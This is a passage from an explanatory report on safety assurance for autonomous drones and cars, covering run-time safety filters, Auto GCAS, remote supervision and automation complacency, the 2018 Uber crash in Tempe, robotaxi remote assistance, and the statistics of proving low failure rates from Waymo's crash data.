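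*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this type of filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup turn, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks. Over 14 test points, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its geofence and altitude limits but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the researchers had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The filter also acted earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. In separate tests, a small drone stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a geofence, which suggests that the parcel drone's task at 90 km/h is realistic. The F-16 tests all used a human pilot, not a learned controller. The lead researcher runs a company that sells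 such technology.

Engineers disagree about which approach runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and recommend barrier methods partly to avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter and computing needs as weaknesses of barrier filters, and favors Simplex for small computers. The F-16 flights support parts of both views. The blended filter took over smoothly, but the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

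### The record of Auto GCAS

The best evidence from operational use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

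In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop it, and their counts of saves do not include the crashes it failed to prevent. But an unconscious pilot in a dive has little other chance, so the saves are convincing. The system is now on the F-35, and Israel will install it on its F-16s, according to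 NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

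Auto GCAS works well partly because its hazard is easy to define. The ground does not move, a map can store its height, and one manoeuvre is nearly always right. These advantages also apply to the parcel drone's geofence, but not to the drone's drop site.

### When the system cannot continue

After a drone brakes at a boundary, it still has to go somewhere. Its minimal-risk condition is the stable state it enters when it cannot continue safely, and the best state depends on what has gone wrong. After losing the radio link, for example, the aircraft can still fly, but the supervisor can no longer intervene.

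| Response | When it suits the parcel fleet | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | The link drops for a few seconds | The battery drains |
| Return to the depot | The link stays down and the aircraft is healthy | A network failure sends all 20 aircraft back at once |
| Land nearby | The battery or a motor is failing | The aircraft comes down on a road or a person |
| Cut the motors | The aircraft is about to leave its permitted area | 15 kg falls on whatever is below |

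These responses keep the drone safe only while they remain available. A drone that has flown too far to get home has lost one of them, even if each step of its route was safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this for cars by checking whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish the mission and avoid restricted areas. The parcel drone's monitor could similarly reject any route that leaves too little battery charge to reach a landing site.

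Aircraft may also need to know each other's condition. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) criticizes F3269 for handling one aircraft at a time, typically by making it loiter or end its flight. The paper proposes that each drone share its health status so that the group can replan. In the parcel fleet, this could let the aircraft return one at a time, if they could still communicate without the failed network.

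Flight termination, deliberately ending the flight by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute, is the last resort. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone study in which crossing a geofence triggers it, to keep the aircraft away from populated areas. That makes sense over farmland, but the parcel drone flies over suburbs throughout. With its motors cut at 100 m and 25 m/s, the drone would fall for 4.5 seconds and land 113 m further on, ignoring air resistance. The monitor would have to terminate the flight at least that far from any place the drone must not hit.

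Stopping is not always safe on the ground either. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian about six metres while pulling over. A backup that always stops can therefore be simple enough to verify and still do the wrong thing. To choose a safe response, the system needs to perceive its surroundings, which is the problem the simple backup was meant to avoid.

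Many developers rely on a person instead. When *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* asked 34 practitioners how their systems handle violations by autonomous components, the most common answers were notifying a human operator and handing over control. The parcel fleet's supervisor could help choose a landing site but could not brake an aircraft within a second.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

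Some monitors check whether an input resembles the training data, and the drone can fly home if the input does not. The simplest method uses the network's own confidence. But *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating critical engineering work, notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most. Other methods look for unusual patterns in the network's internal values.

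In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many such methods in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. They measured how often a monitor rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. On networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, the best add-on method scored about 96% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the familiar ones, but only about 78% when they were similar.

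These scores imply rough detection rates if the monitor's ratings follow two bell curves of equal width. If the owner accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar gardens, a score of 96% means the monitor catches about 80% of unfamiliar ones, and a score of 78% means it catches about 29%. Suppose five of the fleet's 500 daily deliveries go to unfamiliar gardens. The monitor would raise about 25 false alarms a day. It would catch four of the five unfamiliar gardens if they looked very different from the training data, but only one or two if they looked similar.

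An unfamiliar input is also not the same as a dangerous one. A garden with a new kind of statue may be a good place for a parcel, while a picnic blanket on a lawn may look ordinary even though a parcel dropped there could hit someone.

### When the monitor shares the network's mistake

The main objection to run-time assurance is that its proof assumes the system's state is known, but in practice the state is estimated by sensors and software that can be wrong. If a delivery drone's drop monitor uses the same camera image and garden map as the network it checks, it will also approve a drop onto a picnic blanket that the network has mistaken for a safe drop site.

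One reply is to use run-time assurance only for hazards that trusted instruments can measure. Height, position, speed and battery charge cover a large share of what can go wrong with a drone, and measuring them doesn't require a camera to recognise anything. This approach is sound, but the drop still depends on the evidence from learning assurance.

Another option is to give the monitor different sensors. Auto GCAS does this in effect, since it relies on navigation data and a stored map while the pilot relies on eyesight. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where identical copies share the same software faults and diverse designs are the established defence. The parcel drone could carry a heat sensor. Suppose that the network misses one person in 1,000 and the heat sensor one in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss one person in 100,000. But a thick blanket might hide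 a child from both. If the heat sensor missed one in five of the people whom the network missed, both would miss one person in 5,000, which is 20 times worse. The owner would therefore have to measure how often both miss the same person.

Consistency checks, like those of F3269's input manager, help when sources disagree. They can also flag a satellite position that jumps 200 m in a second, which cannot be right. They do not help when every source gives the same wrong answer, and it is not always clear what to do once they find a fault. Auto GCAS switches itself off if a system that supports it fails, because a false reading could make it pull down into the ground instead of up. That is reasonable with a pilot aboard, but a parcel drone that lost its monitor would have nobody to protect it, so it should treat the loss as a reason to land.

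*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) addresses a related problem. An attacker who can reach the controller's software may also be able to reach a monitor built in software, so the paper moves the last line of defence outside the digital system. For the parcel drone, this could be a separate circuit that cuts the motors. The circuit would resist hacking, but it would have even less information about the garden than the network has.

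Designers can also rely less on perception by making its mistakes less harmful. A delivery drone's winch could lower the parcel slowly and stop as soon as the line goes slack, whether the parcel has touched grass or a person. If the drone chooses a spot where a child is sleeping, a parcel that touches the child gently and stops is much less dangerous than one that drops. A trusted monitor can enforce a limit on the winch's speed without recognising what is underneath.

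## Designing remote supervision

Run-time monitors deal with dangers that need a response within about a second. The parcel fleet's supervisor handles slower problems, such as an unfamiliar garden or an approaching storm. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. If this takes 12 seconds, a drone flying at 25 m/s covers 300 m before it receives the command.

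| Step | Time | Distance flown | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 s | 75 m | The supervisor is dealing with another aircraft |
| Understand it | 5 s | 125 m | The display shows that the drone needs help but not why |
| Decide | 2 s | 50 m | The procedures do not cover the case |
| Act | 2 s | 50 m | The right command is three menus down |

The drone then needs another 78 m to brake. A slow radio link matters much less, since a quarter-second delay adds only about 6 m.

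Displays can slow the second step. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, criticizes existing designs for scattering information across camera feeds, maps and panels of readings. The supervisor also needs the authority to act. Someone who must ask a manager before grounding the fleet, or who loses a bonus for every cancelled delivery, may see the danger early and still do nothing.

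### Monitoring, answering alerts and giving advice

The parcel fleet's supervisor intervenes when alerted. In continuous monitoring, a person gets no alert and has to watch the machine constantly for signs of trouble. In remote assistance, the machine requests information or advice but keeps control and can reject the answer. Remote driving is a different job, in which a person steers and brakes over the link.

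Link delay matters most for remote driving. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Remote assistance can tolerate more delay because the vehicle does its own steering and braking. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier researchers who consider it unsafe to make a remote person take over a fast-moving car within seconds, but would allow a takeover below about 16 km/h (10 mph) or after the car has pulled over.

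### The ironies of automation

People are bad at continuous monitoring, although it looks like the easiest of these jobs. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better. Skills fade without practice, yet the operator needs more skill than usual when the machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

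Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's wartime research into radar operators. Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

An alarm helps, but people still need time to respond to it. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A design based on the average would not give the slowest drivers enough time. Most such experiments also test people who have not had time to get bored. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment in which drivers did a memory task while the simulated car drove itself, and the takeover request came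 7 seconds before they would reach a collision ahead. The car had been driving itself for only 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a drone supervisor may have waited three hours.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and only one vehicle to watch, so she was much better placed to intervene than a remote supervisor with 20 aircraft. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

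| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not detected the woman | Looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", never with a path that crossed the car's | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
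| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel, at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded its record of her movement whenever it reclassified her. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

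Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to act during the pause, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. When the alarm sounded, the car was less than 4 m from the woman.

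The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In the simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although Volvo assumed perfect sensors.

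The operator had looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had done so 23 times in the last three minutes. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months earlier. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works.

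### How many machines one person can supervise

Drone operators want each supervisor to cover many aircraft, and a simple formula gives an upper limit, called the fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each parcel drone can fly for 600 seconds between problems and each problem takes the supervisor 30 seconds, one person can supervise at most 600/30 + 1 = 21 aircraft. The fleet has 20 per supervisor, so it appears to be within that limit.

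The formula assumes that aircraft need attention one at a time and that the supervisor switches between them without losing time. If it takes 10 seconds to work out which aircraft has a problem and where it is, the interaction time rises to 40 seconds and the limit falls to 16 aircraft. Alerts can also overlap. Even without the extra 10 seconds, if the times between alerts and the times needed to deal with them vary randomly (following exponential distributions with the averages above), queueing theory gives an average wait of about 83 seconds before the supervisor turns to an alert with 20 aircraft, and about 19 seconds with ten.

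Worse still, some events affect every aircraft at once. If a storm triggers alerts from all 20 and the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, the last aircraft waits 19 × 30 = 570 seconds, or 9.5 minutes. The fan-out is still 21 because the storm changes neither average in the formula.

Experiments suggest that people struggle with far fewer than 20 simultaneous requests. Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through road works, with one to four requests arriving together and 120 seconds to resolve them all. Participants could handle several requests, but their performance suffered, and pilot tests had already shown that four were highly demanding. Participants preferred to choose between paths that the system proposed, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw a path with the mouse. The simulation did not include link delays, which would have made the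 task harder.

Changes in the number of machines also make supervision harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers reported its colour and rated their mental workload. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but people often reported a higher workload after a small reduction than after no change. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy fell. A parcel-fleet supervisor covering a colleague's break should therefore receive the extra aircraft a few at a time. The evidence is modest, because the participants were members of the public recruited online and, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, software could do most of this monitoring. Real supervisors would spend more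 of their time on new problems.

One person can supervise more machines if the machines organise themselves. *GURU* cites field trials for the US defence research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, though the person's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. By contrast, US civil rules allow one small drone per person unless the operator has a waiver.

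### Remote assistance in robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies have the most experience of sharing a few remote staff among many vehicles, but they publish little about it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven refused to reveal how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Average one-way link delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits them.

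The companies' replies describe similar arrangements. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote staff cannot drive the company's trucks, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered should still be able to pull over safely. According to its letter, Tesla makes an exception and lets remote staff drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h), which matches the research that Colley and colleagues cite.

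Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reported in February that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. The article argues that Waymo's figure disproves the idea that these are just remote-controlled cars. It does, since one person could not steer 43 cars, but it does not show that the cars rarely need help. If each request took 15 seconds and the agents were busy half the time, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, nearly three per car.

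According to Waymo's letter, its agents do not watch the cars. They wait in a pool, respond to a request from whichever car needs help, and return to the pool, so Waymo's ratio is not a supervision ratio in the parcel fleet's sense either. The car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. Pooling makes economic sense because an agent waiting for one car still has to be paid. An expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) considered remote operation profitable only if staff do other tasks while they wait.

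A shared pool of remote agents works as long as the cars do not all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but they sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests, followed by a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the congestion.

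Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff called the company's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, points out that staff who treat each car separately may find such a jam hard to clear, because certain cars have to move first.

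Waymo responded by changing the system as well as adding people. An internal alarm now sounds when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole district as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer questions. The parcel fleet could do the same in a storm, with one command for all 20 aircraft instead of 20 separate decisions.

Remote staff can also answer promptly but wrongly. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children and asked remote assistance whether the bus had its signals on. An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's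 use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error, though Senator Markey's office suggests that a slow link or an agent without an American driving licence might.

The companies say their vehicles will reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. A wrong answer to a question of fact is much harder to reject, because the car's software requests an answer when it cannot determine one reliably itself. Keeping the final decision in the vehicle therefore protects against some human mistakes but not others.

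### Blame without control

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

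The charge only partly fits Tempe. The operator had physical control of the car and would have had time to use it if she had been watching the road. But Uber had removed the second person, switched off the automatic braking and left one person with a job that decades of research had shown people do badly. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its account divides responsibility more fairly than the criminal case did.

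Elish's objection applies more strongly to the parcel fleet, because its supervisor cannot prevent a harmful drop that triggers no alert. After such an accident, the owner might cite the supervisor's power to stop any aircraft, even though nobody could have used it to prevent the drop.

There are still good reasons to keep a human supervisor. People can deal with events that no designer foresaw, and some decisions, such as suspending a whole service, need knowledge that no single vehicle has. People are also useful after an accident. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car braked but still struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. None of these tasks depends on a person reacting within a second or watching a screen where nothing happens. The case is much weaker for a supervisor whose main task is to catch the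 machine's sudden mistakes.

How a company treats errors also affects who is blamed. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. Aurora investigates why the error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. Withdrawing an agent may be prudent, but if the company stops there, it could miss a badly worded question or a camera view that hid the bus's signals.

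### Design tests for the human role

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The parcel fleet's owner could answer with results from trials, run mostly in a simulator.

| Test | What the owner does | The design passes if |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Disconnects the supervisor during every type of alert | Each aircraft reaches a safe state by itself |
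| Slow answer | Sends an alert late in a quiet shift and records the slowest responses, not just the average | Even these arrive before the aircraft has to act alone |
| Many alerts | Sends 20 at once | The display puts the most urgent first, and one command can cover the whole fleet |
| Wrong answer | Has the supervisor approve a bad drop point | Another safeguard prevents serious harm |
| Authority | Has the supervisor ground the fleet on a busy day | The supervisor needs no permission and suffers no penalty |
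| No alert | Makes an aircraft choose badly with high confidence | Safety does not depend on the supervisor noticing |

The illustrative fleet would pass the first test for unanswered questions about drop points, but if all 20 aircraft flew home at once, the owner would have to test the landings as well as the alerts. The last test is the hardest to pass. If the supervisor had to approve a picture of every drop, the queue would return. At 30 seconds each, 500 deliveries a day would take more than four hours to check, and people stop looking carefully when almost every picture shows a good drop point. The owner would do better to rely on the slow winch and a heat sensor, and to claim no credit for the supervisor's vigilance.

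## Working out what testing can prove

The parcel fleet's owner can test the supervisor's job in a simulator within days. It takes far longer to show that the aircraft lose control less than once in 10,000 flight hours, the SAIL IV limit, because a short accident-free record proves very little.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of flying T hours without one is then e<sup>−rT</sup>. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the owner must fly for so long that a fleet failing at rate r would have at most a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

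e<sup>−rT</sup> ≤ 1 − C, which gives T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the owner needs 3/r hours without a failure. One failure raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The last column below is for the illustrative fleet of 20 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Hours needed with one failure | Time for the fleet with no failure |
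|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−4</sup> (loss of control at SAIL IV) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 6 months |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> (deaths on the ground under SORA) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 51 years |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> (catastrophic failure of an airliner) | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 51,000 years |

A fleet that only just meets the limit will probably fail this test. A fleet whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance rises to 74%. The owner therefore needs a fleet with a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of proving that it meets it.

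The owner also has to fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose the owner plans to stop at 30,000 hours if there are no failures and to continue to 47,000 if there is one. A fleet whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Two classic calculations

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure.

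The two NASA researchers also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model. Engineers fix each bug they find, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would reach the required reliability after removing 23 bugs, but testing ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, contains a similar warning about statistical testing.

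Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure rule to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If there were deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 of them, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are much more common, so Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles might be enough for those.

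All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, which requires the software and its surroundings to stay the same. If the parcel fleet's owner updates the software every month, each version flies about 4,800 hours. If a version flies those hours without a failure, the owner can claim no more than one loss of control in 1,600 hours. The owner may argue that an update was too small to matter, but needs evidence from outside the flight record to show it.

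Changes in the surroundings have the same effect, since a clean record from calm summer days is weak evidence of safety in winter gales. The hours may not be independent either. Twenty aircraft in the same gale add 20 hours to the total for every hour they fly, but they test the fleet against only one gale.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison for about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports it with 95% confidence intervals.

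| Type of crash | Compared by | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |

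The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is subject to enough random variation that the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The two comparisons handle this mismatch differently. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They rated only 22% of the 736 incidents in their final sample, which covered several companies, as at least a "maybe". Their judgement is subjective but independent of Waymo's.

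The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, the smallest reduction of any type. Teoh and colleagues' figures help explain this. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

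The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's researchers led it. No other American robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for a similar study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report, but that mix cannot show how often a company's vehicles crash.

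### Deaths

Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. That is a higher rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, as Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper (2026) for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*.

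The calculation is correct, but two deaths are too few to support a conclusion. At the national average of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average 1.6 deaths over 127 million miles and would have two or more almost half the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because when someone dies in a collision between two cars, the national rate counts the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi fleet's rate counts the whole death but only the fleet's own miles.

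Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In August, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death would belong in a count of all crashes involving a Waymo, but probably not in a count of those the robotaxi caused.

Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that about 2 billion miles would be enough. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in late 2031 or early 2032, or sooner if its fleet grows as planned.

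Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many of the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already have. The simulations cannot reveal new kinds that only a robotaxi would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

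### Objections to the comparison

Critics' first objection is to the kind of roads Waymo has driven on. Henry Liu, who leads Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing driverless cars, told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons leave freeways out of the human figures, and Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But in Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes still happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because nobody has separate mileage for each speed limit.

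The choice of human crash rate can greatly change the estimated reduction in crashes within one city. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's rate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, while the IIHS rate covers police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, and the IIHS method gives 76%. Across all cities the results are close, at 82% and 81%, although they cover different periods.

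Another objection is that human averages include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it measures the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which answers a related complaint about old cars but leaves the objection about drunk drivers open. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 90% lower than for recent human-driven models, close to the 92% reduction against all vehicles.

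Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82%.

Koopman's objection to pooling data from different software versions is harder to answer. A bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight, so Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major changes. Waymo argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that it checks every release before use. But the fleet is now large enough to split some of the data. At 6 million miles a week, a month of driving would result in about 98 injury crashes at the human rate and 17 at Waymo's, a difference far too large to be chance.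 Waymo could publish injury figures for each major release, though a month is too short for firm conclusions about serious injuries.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to sceptics that Waymo's data are open to outside researchers, although none had used them for such a comparison. IIHS researchers have since done so. Their result makes it hard to argue that Waymo's safety advantage comes from its choice of method, at least for ordinary and injury crashes on the city streets they studied. The result does not apply to freeways, snow or other companies' cars.

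### Scenario tests

The parcel fleet's owner cannot wait for the aircraft to fly hundreds of millions of miles, so has to learn more from each flight. One way is to list difficult situations and test the aircraft in them directly, much as a driving examiner asks a learner to turn across traffic.

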